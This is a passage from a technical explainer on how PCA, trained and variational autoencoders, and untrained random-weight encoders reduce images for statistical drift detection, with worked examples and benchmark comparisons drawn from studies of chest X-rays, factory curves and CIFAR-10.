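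In the earlier example of three independent variables with variances 100, 25 and 1, with K = 2, keeping the first two variables gives an average error of 1. Keeping the first and third gives 25, and keeping the last two gives 100, but neither is a local minimum. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that linear networks of any depth also have no local minimum worse than the best one. Training can still slow down near a saddle point. In another paper on linear networks, Baldi noted that the saddle points with the lowest error are the hardest to leave, because fewer directions lead away from them.

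The minimum determines the retained subspace but not the code. For any invertible K × K matrix C, the encoder C⁻¹B and the decoder AC give the same reconstructions as B and A. Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a random-looking C, so each code number would be a mixture of components.

This mixing can weaken tests of single code numbers, although it does not change the retained signal, which depends only on the subspace. Suppose the two retained components have variances of 100 and 1, and the mean of the second moves by 2. A test on the second component has a signal of 2²/1 = 4. If the code consists of the sum and the difference of the components, each divided by √2, both code numbers have a variance of 50.5 and their means move by √2. The signal in each is only 2/50.5 ≈ 0.04, so a test on one code number needs about 100 times as many inputs. As with random projections, the remedy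 is to run PCA on the codes of separate reference data and test the resulting coordinates.

An autoencoder can improve on PCA's reconstructions only if its decoder is nonlinear. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) shows that the linear analysis still applies when the encoder is flexible but the decoder is linear. A linear decoder can only produce points in a flat subspace of at most K dimensions, and the best reconstruction is the closest point in that subspace, which PCA already finds.

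### A code that follows a curve

Suppose normal inputs are points on a circle of radius 1, with every angle θ equally likely, and K = 1. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can keep only half of it. If PCA keeps the horizontal coordinate, it cannot distinguish a point at the top of the circle from the one directly below it. An autoencoder can use the angle as its code and rebuild the point as (cos θ, sin θ), with almost no error. (The error cannot be exactly zero everywhere, because a continuous encoder must give some pair of opposite points the same code. Training can confine the problem to a very short stretch of the circle.)

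The table shows how two shifts affect each reduction, measured by the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. A KS test estimates this gap.

| Shift | Horizontal coordinate | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| All points move to the upper half of the circle | 0 | 0.50 |
| The radius grows from 1 to 1.2 | 0.19 | 0 |

A test on the angle detects the move to the upper half, which PCA misses completely. But it cannot detect the change in radius, however many inputs it uses, while a test on the horizontal coordinate would usually detect that change with a few hundred inputs in each sample.

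Similar curves occur in image data. Photographs of one object from different angles trace a loop through pixel space, and PCA may need many components to represent it. A change in contrast moves every image towards or away from the average image, much like a change in radius. The text embeddings that Kaleche studied may also suit a nonlinear code, since their intrinsic dimension was far below the number of principal components needed to represent them.

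### Inputs unlike the training data

The circle example also shows that the loss does not determine how an encoder treats new kinds of input. Suppose a second encoder multiplies the angle by the radius. All training points have a radius of 1, so both encoders give them the same codes and have the same training error. When the radius grows to 1.2, the first encoder's codes stay the same, but the second's spread out by 20%. The largest gap between the second encoder's old and new cumulative distributions is then about 0.08, which a KS test can detect with roughly 500 inputs in each sample.

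Baldi and Hornik point out that a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error on a new input equals the input's distance from the leading subspace. The code depends only on the part of the input inside that subspace, so an input unlike the training data can have an ordinary code and a very large error. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection* and similar work use that error to look for change, but a test on the codes does not.

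A two-sample test can detect a shift even when no single code is unusual. If a scanner fault gives 10% of images almost the same ordinary code, that code becomes too common, and a test with enough images can detect the change. The shift is undetectable only if the codes of the new images have the same distribution as those of normal images. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) similarly distinguishes drift in a population from single abnormal images, which can appear without drift.

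### What squared error neglects

Squared error adds up over pixels and averages over images, so large and common features dominate it. Suppose a chest X-ray has 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1. If the reconstruction leaves out a lesion that brightens a 10 × 10 patch by 0.1, the squared error for that image rises by 100 × 0.1² = 1. If one image in 100 has such a lesion, the average error rises by 0.01. Leaving out variations in overall brightness with a standard deviation of 0.02 raises the average error by 50,176 × 0.02² ≈ 20, about 2,000 times as much. With few numbers in the code, training will therefore favour brightness over the lesion.

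Recording the strength of fine grain in the code does not reduce an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error. Suppose a pixel in a grainy area varies around its average with variance σ², and the code does not contain its exact value. A decoder that outputs the average has an expected squared error of σ², while one that outputs realistic but independent grain has an error of 2σ². The best reconstruction is therefore smooth, whether the grain is strong or weak. An encoder may still respond to grain or to a small lesion, but the loss does not ensure that it will.

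PCA and autoencoders trained to minimise squared error both favour large features over small ones. A nonlinear autoencoder can keep small features that PCA drops if it needs fewer numbers to describe the large ones. However, Balestriero and LeCun found that convolutional and fully connected autoencoders learned to reconstruct the leading principal components first, and the trailing ones only after long training. An engineer who stops training when the reconstructions look good may therefore have a code that still neglects fine detail.

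Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to what else the code contains. In one of Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, models with the same reconstruction error had classification accuracies ranging from 50% to almost 90% on a ten-class set of photographs. They did not test for shift, but choosing the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error may likewise not give a shift test the most power. They also proved that training an autoencoder to fill in masked parts of an image can make its features more useful for recognition, while adding Gaussian noise to the inputs does not. The benefit of masking depended on the size and shape of the masks and on the dataset.

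Neglecting the trailing components matters more if a deployed classifier relies on them, and the evidence on whether classifiers do is mixed. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, Balestriero and LeCun trained one classifier on the leading components that explained 90% of the variance and another on the trailing components that explained 20%. The first reached 45% accuracy and the second 55%. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) compared groups with equal numbers of components and found that the leading group was usually the most informative. On CIFAR-10, the last group gave 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

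These results are compatible, because the last 20% of the variance is probably spread over thousands of components that can together contain a lot of information about the class, even if each may contain little. Ramesh and colleagues also found that networks trained on complete images relied mainly on the leading components, so a code that neglects the trailing ones may still contain much of the information an ordinary classifier uses.

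### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness and a penalty to the code. For each code number k, the encoder produces a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k. During training, the decoder receives a random draw z_k from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The loss for one input is

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(z)\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\right).$$

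The second term is the KL divergence between the distribution of the code for this input and a standard normal distribution. It is zero only if every μ_k is 0 and every σ_k is 1, in which case the code carries no information about the input. Increasing the constant s² gives this penalty more weight relative to the reconstruction error.

As a result, a VAE may ignore part of the input even when some of its code numbers are unused. For linear networks and independent Gaussian variables, we can work out exactly when this happens. If a variable's variance λ is greater than s², the best code for it reduces the first term by ½(λ/s² − 1) on average and adds a smaller amount, ½ ln(λ/s²), to the penalty. If λ is smaller than s², no code for that variable reduces the first term by more than it adds to the penalty.

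If three variables have variances of 100, 25 and 1, an ordinary autoencoder with a three-number code can keep all of them. A linear VAE with s² = 2 keeps the first two and gives the third no weight, so a shift in the third variable, however large, doesn't change the distribution of the VAE's codes.

Monitors should test the means μ_k rather than the random draws, which add noise. In this example, the means keep the whole signal from a mean shift in either of the first two variables, while the draws keep 98% of it for the first variable and 92% for the second.

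The penalty also pulls the codes of training inputs towards a standard normal distribution, with most values between −2 and 2. Because it applies only to the training data, a new kind of input may still get a code near zero, in the middle of that range.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from a hospital. They used a ready-made autoencoder from TorchXRayVision, a library of chest X-ray models, to turn each image into a code of 512 numbers. They then compared three detectors, all using the MMD test. One used the codes, one used the 14 outputs of the classifier they were monitoring, and one used both, normalised separately and joined into one list.

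To look for the effect of COVID-19, Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, 30 days apart, and moved these periods forward through time. When the number of patients fell, they lengthened the periods until each had 500 images. The combined detector found a change after the pandemic began and another at the end of the first wave, both with a delay. They plotted this result only for the combined detector, so it does not show whether the autoencoder codes alone would have detected the changes. The codes may also have responded to changes in who came to the hospital, because visits for other illnesses fell just as the typical lung patterns of COVID-19 became common.

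They compared the detectors directly on simulated shifts. For each shift, they tested 4,000 reference images against 4,000 target images, having replaced between 5% and 50% of an ordinary target sample with images of patients from one group, such as one sex, age range or hospital site. They repeated each test ten times. The combined detector was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone, but the classifier outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the combination. The autoencoder's 512 code values therefore added little to the classifier's 14 outputs for these shifts. This does not isolate the effect of training on reconstruction, because the two reductions also differed greatly in size.

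Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. The combined detector found a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain such differences, but part of this difference comes from how they defined an increase. If a group makes up a share π of normal patients, replacing a fraction ε of the sample with patients from that group raises its share by ε(1 − π). The 5% increase took the younger group from 6% of patients to about 11%, while the 30% increase took the older group from 62% to about 73%. The stated increases differed by a factor of 6, but the actual changes in share differed by a factor of about 2.4.

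This cannot be the whole explanation. The detectors were better at finding an increase in inpatients than in outpatients, even though the same nominal increase changed the share of outpatients more, because inpatients made up 57% of patients and outpatients 19%. Detection must also depend on how different a group's images look from the rest.

### Why one X-ray monitor replaced its autoencoder

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor that combines the appearance of the images, the classifier's outputs and records such as the type of scan. An earlier version measured appearance with a VAE they had trained on PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays. They replaced the VAE's 128-number code with 1,024 numbers from MedImageInsight, a large network (a "foundation model") trained on many kinds of medical image.

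Their reasons were mostly practical. Training a VAE takes data and computing power, and they expected each hospital to need its own model, perhaps with separate ones for different types of scan. Retraining the encoder changes what the codes mean, so old reference codes cannot be compared with new ones. They also judged that the VAE could not capture the complexity of medical images.

Merkow and colleagues add that a locally trained encoder "itself drifts as inputs evolve". A frozen encoder does not change, so the problem must be that its codes describe new images less well as the images move away from the training data. Retraining an autoencoder requires a new set of reference values, as does refitting PCA on new data. A foundation model avoids this only as long as nobody updates it.

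They tested the new monitor on 90,581 chest X-ray studies taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. The appearance score rose sharply in mid-March 2020, as did the scores for the classifier outputs and the records. They did not report how the old VAE performed on the same images, so this does not show that the new encoder detects shifts better. The share of images taken with portable machines rose from 28% in the reference period to 51% afterwards, a change so large that a much simpler encoder might have detected it too.

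### Drift in factory measurements

Autoencoders did well in *A Method to Benchmark High-Dimensional Process Drift Detection*. Wolf and Windisch (2024) simulated curves such as the force a press applies as it moves. These curves gradually change shape as a tool wears. They created three datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 curves, with 100 or 400 measurements per curve and one, two or three periods of drift. Only 0.1% to 2% of the curves belonged to these periods. They generated each dataset five times with different random numbers.

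Some detectors compared the autoencoder codes of neighbouring groups of curves. Others grouped similar curves into clusters or reduced each curve to a simple summary, such as its average. Autoencoder detectors were among the best on all three datasets. MMD tests on whole codes did better than KS tests on the average of the code numbers. This fits with the fact that training can mix components arbitrarily.

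The rankings warrant some caution. On the dataset with one period of drift, random guessing had the highest AUC of any detector. Wolf and Windisch therefore proposed a score that measures how well the detected periods overlap with the true ones, and this score ranked random guessing near the bottom. On the dataset with three periods, no detector could recover the periods.

The benchmark did not include PCA, so it also gives no evidence that nonlinear codes are better than PCA. The formulas for the curves suggest that PCA would have done well, because eight or fewer components could represent every curve almost perfectly. In two of the datasets, each curve is a polynomial with eight coefficients plus measurement noise, so without the noise the curves lie in an eight-dimensional linear subspace. The remaining dataset uses the formula w₀x sin(πx − w₁) + w₂x, which expands to a weighted sum of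 x sin(πx), x cos(πx) and x, so three dimensions are enough.

### Trained codes in recent studies

Several recent monitoring studies use a classifier's internal features or outputs instead of autoencoder codes. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests the features that a classifier computes just before its final layer. Badea and colleagues applied PCA to the same kind of features. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital records, compared random projections, PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA and classifier outputs, and used the classifier outputs for monitoring. *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models*, a study of port surveillance, includes an autoencoder as a baseline but does not train it.

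This preference is consistent with Kore and colleagues' finding that classifier outputs were nearly as sensitive as outputs and codes combined. Their study does not show whether a trained autoencoder is better than PCA, because it did not test PCA either. When no suitable classifier is available, an autoencoder has the advantage that it can learn from unlabelled data.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, still use trained codes, but do not rely on reconstruction alone. They wanted to know whether two sets of road tests for self-driving cars involved the same mix of traffic situations. Their encoder compresses a record of the car, the surrounding traffic and the road into a code. They train it to minimise

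$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + L_{\text{attributes}},$$

where the second term measures how badly the code predicts selected features of the driving behaviour. This addition addresses the neglect of small details, because a feature can affect the loss even if it contributes little to the reconstruction error. The engineer has to choose those features in advance, however, and the loss still says nothing about changes that affect neither them nor the reconstruction.

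Lu and colleagues compare the codes by training a classifier to tell which set of tests each code came from. If the best possible classifier is right with probability a, the total variation distance between the two distributions of codes is exactly 2a − 1. A trained classifier can only give a lower bound. In a synthetic example with a small local difference, their classifier was right 53.1% of the time, which implies a distance of at least about 0.06, ignoring sampling error. The original records may differ by more than their codes do.

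## Why can an untrained autoencoder detect shift?

An untrained autoencoder (UAE) is an encoder that keeps its random starting weights and is used without a decoder. Because the encoder is a fixed function of the image, a change in the images can change the distribution of its codes, as with a linear random projection. Unlike a linear projection, the encoder can also produce a different average code when the spread or texture of the images changes but their average does not.

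An untrained autoencoder needs no training data and its random weights cannot overfit, so an engineer can use the whole record of normal inputs as the reference sample. But its code is not adapted to the data or to the monitored model's task.

### From image to code

Rabanser and colleagues gave their UAE the same layout as their trained encoder. The worked example in Alibi Detect's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10* also uses this layout, with these sizes:

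| Stage | Output | Total numbers | Part of the image behind each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 32 × 32 pixels, 3 colours | 3,072 | one colour value |
| First convolution | 16 × 16 positions, 64 filters | 16,384 | 4 × 4 pixels |
| Second convolution | 8 × 8 positions, 128 filters | 8,192 | 10 × 10 pixels |
| Third convolution | 4 × 4 positions, 512 filters | 8,192 | 22 × 22 pixels |
| Fully connected layer | 32 outputs | 32 | the whole image |

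Each filter in the first layer has 48 random weights, one for each colour value in a 4 × 4 patch. The filter computes a weighted sum of these values, and a ReLU function, max(0, x), replaces negative sums with zero. One random filter may respond mostly to brightness, another to an edge or a contrast between colours. Each later layer processes the previous layer's outputs in the same way, so it responds to combinations of these patterns over larger areas.

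Each filter moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid and blurs information about exact position. But the number of filters grows, so the first layer turns 3,072 numbers into 16,384. Most of the compression happens in the last layer, where each output is a random weighted sum of 8,192 numbers. The encoder is therefore a random nonlinear expansion followed by a linear random projection.

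The untrained autoencoder also gives some weight to every pixel, whereas a sparse random projection may ignore many of them. Away from the edges, each colour value contributes to 256 weighted sums in the first layer.

### How a change in spread becomes a change in mean

Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The mean after a ReLU is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,x)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{x}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/(2s^2)}\,dx = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

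Doubling s from 1 to 2 raises the mean of the ReLU output, max(0, x), from about 0.40 to 0.80. Any linear projection of such variables still has mean 0, so a test that compares only means, such as Hotelling's, cannot detect the change there. The ReLU output's mean changes because max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The first term is linear and keeps mean 0, but the second measures the size of x regardless of its sign, so its mean grows with s.

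A KS test could still detect the change after a linear projection, because the spread of the output doubles, which makes the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions 0.16. If the projection instead sums many independent ReLU outputs with random weights, its spread doubles and its mean also moves, typically by about 0.68 of the old standard deviation. This widens the gap to 0.28, so the test needs about a third as many images.

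The gain would be much larger without the random signs in the last layer, which make most of the individual changes cancel. A plain average of 100 ReLU outputs would move by 6.8 times its pre-shift standard deviation.

Changes in the correlation between pixels can affect the mean in the same way. For example, suppose a filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, and both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation falls to 0.45, the standard deviation of the difference rises from 0.45 to 1.05, and its mean after a ReLU rises from 0.18 to 0.42. Blur lowers this mean because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

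The ReLU turns a change in the spread of a filter's output into a clear change in its mean only when the output is often close to zero. If the output's mean is 3, doubling its standard deviation from 1 to 2 moves the mean after the ReLU by only 0.06, because the ReLU changes only negative values, which are rare here. The Alibi Detect example scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 without subtracting an average, so a bright patch can push many filters' outputs far from zero. Subtracting the average reference image first might make the encoder more sensitive to noise and texture.

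Some changes in the shape of a distribution also barely affect the ReLU's output, because the ReLU is applied after the filter. If independent noise changes from Gaussian to uniform with the same variance, the mean of max(0, x) for a single pixel rises from 0.399 to 0.433. But the filter first takes a weighted sum of 48 values, which is nearly Gaussian in both cases, so the mean after the ReLU rises by less than 0.001.

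### Random features and kernels

Random nonlinear features also have a close connection to the MMD test. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, set out to make kernel methods faster. They projected each input onto K random directions and passed the results through a wave:

$$z_j(x) = \sqrt{2/K}\,\cos(\omega_j^\top x + b_j), \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

The offsets b_j are uniform between 0 and 2π, and the distribution of the directions ω_j depends on the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, it is Gaussian. The products z_j(x)z_j(y), added up over j, then approximate k(x, y). Putting this approximation into the MMD formula gives

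$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \|\bar z_{\text{ref}} - \bar z_{\text{target}}\|^2,$$

where each z̄ is a sample's average feature vector. An MMD test is thus roughly a comparison of means after a random nonlinear map, which is how it can detect more than a change in the original means.

*Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) uses a more general formula, in which a kernel is the average of φ(x, θ)φ(y, θ) over random parameters θ. A layer of random weights followed by ReLUs fits this formula with φ(x, θ) = max(0, θᵀx), so it also approximates a kernel, but not the Gaussian one. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021) describes a whole random network as a stack of nonlinear random projections.

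The connection explains why random features can be useful, but 32 of them may not be enough. For distant points, whose true similarity is close to 0, the error of Rahimi and Recht's approximation has a standard deviation of about 0.18 with 32 features and 0.045 with 500. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) shows that an approximate MMD test with a fixed number of features is inconsistent, meaning that for some shifts its power does not approach 100% however much data is added.

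Recent two-sample tests therefore use more features. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur report only a small drop in power compared with the exact version of their test. At Trendyol, Pullu and colleagues turned 11 columns into 200 random features. Their test detected 80.4% of strong simulated shifts, averaged over four types of shift, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. It was unreliable when the simulation altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels. These tests use random features to expand the data or to speed up a kernel, whereas the UAE's last step compresses thousands of features to 32.

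### Does the benefit come from convolution or nonlinearity?

Before random networks were used to detect shift, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, tried to explain why networks with random filters had done almost as well as trained ones on some image recognition tasks. They studied networks that apply a random filter across a region, square the results and add them up. They proved that, apart from effects at the region's edges, the input that produces the strongest response is a regular wave at the filter's strongest frequency, and moving the wave sideways doesn't change the response. So even a network with a random filter detects a particular texture, wherever it appears in the region.

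They then tested the effect of convolution separately. The convolutional networks applied the same random filter at every location, while the others used a different random filter at each one. Both kinds squared and added the filter outputs in the same way, and a trained linear classifier used the resulting features to recognise objects. Convolution raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on photographs of toys and 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The networks without convolution still did significantly better than a classifier trained on raw pixels.

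This suggests that much of the benefit for recognition came from the nonlinearity and the pooling, but the result may not carry over to shift detection. Rabanser and colleagues' encoder has no such pooling, and its last layer gives each position different weights, so its code is sensitive to movement. Saxe and colleagues also measured recognition by a trained classifier, not the power of a two-sample test.

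No shift-detection experiment appears to have separated the effect of convolution from that of nonlinearity. Rabanser and colleagues compared the UAE with a sparse linear projection, which has neither, so the comparison cannot show which one matters. Two simple changes to the encoder would test them separately. Removing the ReLUs would turn it into a linear random projection with local structure, and using a different filter at each position would remove the convolution but keep the nonlinearity.

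### Which image changes affect random features?

Lee, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, altered 50,000 photographs and measured how far the networks' features moved, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features. The table gives their results for changes of medium strength. Inception and VGG are convolutional networks, and Swin is a transformer, which combines information from different parts of an image. The networks produce features on different scales, so distances are comparable only within a row.

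| Network | Blur | Noise | Colour, brightness and contrast | Half the images from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 50.1 |
| VGG, random | 0.54 | 0.02 | 4.29 | 0.09 |
| Swin, random | 1.77 | 0.04 | 449.6 | 14.3 |

Both random networks responded most to colour and brightness and least to noise. For VGG, the change in colour produced about 200 times the distance that noise did. The trained network responded most to the change in content. Lee and colleagues consider the weak response to noise an advantage of random features, since people barely notice the noise either. But this weak response is a drawback for a shift monitor if the noise makes a classifier fail.

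These distances do not measure power, because a test can detect even a small distance if that distance varies little between samples. They are still consistent with the Alibi Detect example, which uses a UAE and runs KS tests on its 32 outputs to compare 5,000 normal CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 corrupted ones. The Bonferroni threshold is again about 0.0016.

| Corruption | Classifier accuracy | Outputs below the threshold | Smallest p-value |
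|---|---|---|---|
| None (5,000 other images) | 93% | 0 of 32 | 0.055 |
| Brightness | 89% | 32 of 32 | displayed as 0 |
| Motion blur | 63% | 18 of 32 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Pixelation | 37% | 1 of 32 | 0.0002 |
| Gaussian noise | 22% | 10 of 32 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Tests on the UAE's outputs detected all four corruptions, but the strength of the evidence was only weakly related to how much each corruption harmed the classifier. Brightness changed every UAE output but hardly affected the classifier. Pixelation cut accuracy to 37%, yet only one UAE output revealed the shift. If that output had shown the same gap in samples half the size, its p-value would have been about 0.02, too large for detection. When the same tests used the classifier's outputs, all ten p-values for pixelation were small enough to be displayed as 0.

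The UAE's advantage in this example is speed, as encoding and testing 10,000 images took less than 0.2 seconds, compared with almost 2 seconds for the classifier outputs. Seldon still lists random encoders among Alibi Detect's built-in reductions, and says that reductions that don't rely on the classifier usually detect changes in the inputs. The library's UAE class, in the `alibi_detect.cd.pytorch.preprocess` module, accepts either an encoder network or just the shape of the inputs and the number of outputs.

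### How much depends on the random draw?

The Alibi Detect example fixes the random seed, so its p-values come from a single draw of the weights. With another draw, the test could have missed the pixelation or detected it more clearly. Lee and colleagues used five seeds when they compared real and generated images. In the ImageNet comparisons, the standard deviation of the Fréchet distance across seeds was 29% to 66% of its average for the random convolutional networks, but only 1% to 6% for the random transformers. They recommend using transformers and averaging over several seeds.

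Part of that variation may be harmless for a shift test. If another draw of the random weights makes all the features 1.5 times as large, the Fréchet distance grows 2.25-fold, but a KS test, or an MMD test with a median bandwidth, gives the same result. They also found a problem that is more worrying for a monitor. Distances in random feature spaces fluctuated as they gradually added faulty images, which they consider risky when two distributions differ only subtly.

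Architecture matters too. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), measures of image quality and variety followed the same trend with 64 outputs of a random VGG network as with 4,096 trained features. That result comes from generated faces and does not show that 32 outputs of a much smaller network would detect a shift. Random choices elsewhere in the pipeline can also hurt test power. *DUAL* (2025) found that picking kernels at random instead of by a standard rule generally lowered the power of three two-sample tests and made it more variable.

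A monitor can depend less on one random draw of weights by combining several random encoders, as it can with random projections. The engineer must save the encoders' weights, because if a restart draws new weights while the monitor keeps its old reference codes, the new codes will differ from the reference codes even if the images have not changed.

Random networks can also cause numerical problems. *CETUS* (2026), which compared radar images of Earth and Saturn's moon Titan, obtained numerically invalid permutation results for an untrained transformer, but not for the trained encoders. Random networks can produce features with extremely small differences. Lee and colleagues had to multiply the Fréchet distances from their random Inception network by 10¹⁴ to make them readable. Rescaling each output to variance 1 on the reference data and calculating in high precision should reduce the risk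 of rounding errors.

Some shifts are undetectable whatever the seed. For almost any image, a small enough change leaves every ReLU on the same side of zero, so the encoder acts on that change as a linear map. Like any linear reduction to 32 numbers, it therefore misses such changes in at least 3,040 directions. With a UAE, however, these directions usually differ from image to image, so adding one fixed pattern to all images is much less likely to leave every code unchanged than with a linear reduction.

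## What happened when the reductions were compared on the same shifts?

Rabanser and colleagues ran all four reductions on the same shifted images. They first posted their benchmark in 2018 and published the final version at NeurIPS in 2019. In the final version, the untrained autoencoder detected the most shifts. PCA detected the fewest with KS tests, but with MMD tests the four reductions' detection rates were within 7 percentage points of each other.

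### How the benchmark worked

The images came from MNIST, where each digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and from CIFAR-10. The reductions and networks learned from 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, Rabanser and colleagues then split another 20,000 images into two halves, kept one half as the reference sample and altered the other in one of ten ways:

- They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. These count as three shifts.
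- They rotated, moved and zoomed images by random amounts, at three strengths. The weakest used rotations of 10 degrees and movements of 5% of the image, and the strongest used 90 degrees and 40%.
- They made adversarial changes, which are small changes calculated to make a classifier fail.
- They removed images of one class.
- They removed images of one class and also applied medium rotations, movements and zooms to half of the images.
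- They kept only images of one class and applied the same medium changes to some of them.

They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, or removed those shares of the class. They repeated each comparison on five random splits and tested with 10 to 10,000 target images, or up to 1,000 for MMD. Every reduction produced 32 numbers per image, and every test used α = 0.05, with the Bonferroni correction for KS tests. At a given sample size, a reduction's detection rate is therefore an average over 10 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 300 comparisons.

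| Reduction | KS tests, 10,000 target images | MMD test, 1,000 target images |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 72% | 55% |
| PCA | 63% | 55% |
| SRP | 68% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 77% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 69% | 59% |
| Classifier outputs, for comparison | 79% | 50% |

The ranking of the reductions depends on the test. The outputs of a classifier trained on the original task came first with KS tests and last with MMD. The two columns use different sample sizes, so they do not show which test is better.

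PCA's rate with KS tests is 9 points below the rate for raw pixels, as we would expect if the 32 leading components lost some of the shifts. The untrained autoencoder's rate is 5 points above the rate for raw pixels. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the best possible test, because KS tests on 3,072 separate pixel values are far from optimal.

### How large is the sampling error?

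If the 300 comparisons were independent, the difference between two rates near 70% would have a standard error of about 4 points. PCA's 14-point deficit against the untrained autoencoder would then be clear, and its 9-point deficit against the raw pixels would be fairly convincing. Gaps of 5 points or less could easily be due to chance, as could every gap among the four reductions in the MMD column.

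But the comparisons are not independent. The five splits of a dataset divide the same 20,000 images in different ways, and with 10,000 target images each split uses nearly all of them. If the five splits always agreed, there would effectively be only 60 comparisons. The standard error of a difference would be about 8 points, and even the 14-point gap would be less than two standard errors. Rabanser and colleagues also fitted the reductions on the same training images throughout. If they kept the same random weights too, the results for SRP and the untrained autoencoder each depend on a single random draw.

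The comparison is more precise than this suggests because all the reductions were tested on the same shifted images, so a shift that was unusually easy to detect in one split was easy for all of them. To calculate the real error, we would need to know how often two reductions disagreed on the same comparison, which we can't tell from averages. The untrained autoencoder probably beat PCA in this benchmark with KS tests, but the order of the other reductions is much less certain.

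### How the kernel changed the ranking

The 2018 version gave a very different picture of the MMD test. These are its detection rates with 1,000 target images, next to those in the final version:

| Reduction | 2018 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 18% | 55% |
| PCA | 28% | 55% |
| SRP | 19% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 59% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 58% | 59% |

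In 2018, the autoencoders seemed to detect at least twice as many shifts as PCA and three times as many as SRP. The likely reason is the kernel, which was exp(−½‖x − y‖²) for every reduction. Suppose CIFAR-10 values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The squared distance between two images then averages about 2 × 3,072 × 0.25² = 384, and their similarity is around exp(−192), which is practically zero. PCA and SRP preserve most of this distance, so nearly every pair of images had a similarity near zero and the test could hardly tell the samples apart. Autoencoder codes can have a much smaller scale, which would explain why the same kernel worked for them.

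A reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues asked whether the choice of kernel could affect the results. The final version sets the kernel's bandwidth from the median distance between points, and most of the autoencoders' lead disappears. For raw pixels, PCA and SRP, the choice of kernel apparently made more difference than the choice of reduction.

The change also affected the comparison between tests. In the 2018 version, separate KS tests generally beat MMD on the same reduced data, which Rabanser and colleagues called surprising. In 2021, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt instead cited the benchmark as finding the two approaches comparable.

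The KS results changed less. The rates with 10,000 images rose by 2 to 7 points. The five options kept the same order, with the untrained autoencoder first, then the raw pixels, the trained autoencoder, SRP and PCA. This confirms the order only weakly, because both versions used the same two datasets and the same kinds of shift.

### Easy and hard shifts

With 1,000 target images and the MMD test, the untrained autoencoder detected strong noise in every comparison, weak noise in 7% of comparisons and class removal in 30%. The standard error of the 30% figure is about 8 percentage points.

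Rabanser and colleagues published the corresponding results for PCA, SRP and the trained autoencoder only as graphs of p-values, with no detection rates. But the 2018 version of their paper gives averages over groups of methods for all ten shifts. The last column gives the average for the two autoencoders, whose MMD results changed little between versions.

| Shift | Classifier outputs, KS, 10,000 images | Average of all methods, KS column | Both autoencoders, MMD, 1,000 images |
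|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 10% | 23% | 12% |
| Medium noise | 38% | 41% | 39% |
| Strong noise | 100% | 87% | 97% |
| Small rotation, movement and zoom | 97% | 58% | 51% |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 100% | 83% | 66% |
| Large rotation, movement and zoom | 100% | 91% | 81% |
| Adversarial changes | 45% | 38% | 32% |
| Class removal | 72% | 60% | 34% |
| Medium image changes and class removal | 100% | 97% | 78% |
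| One class only, with medium image changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

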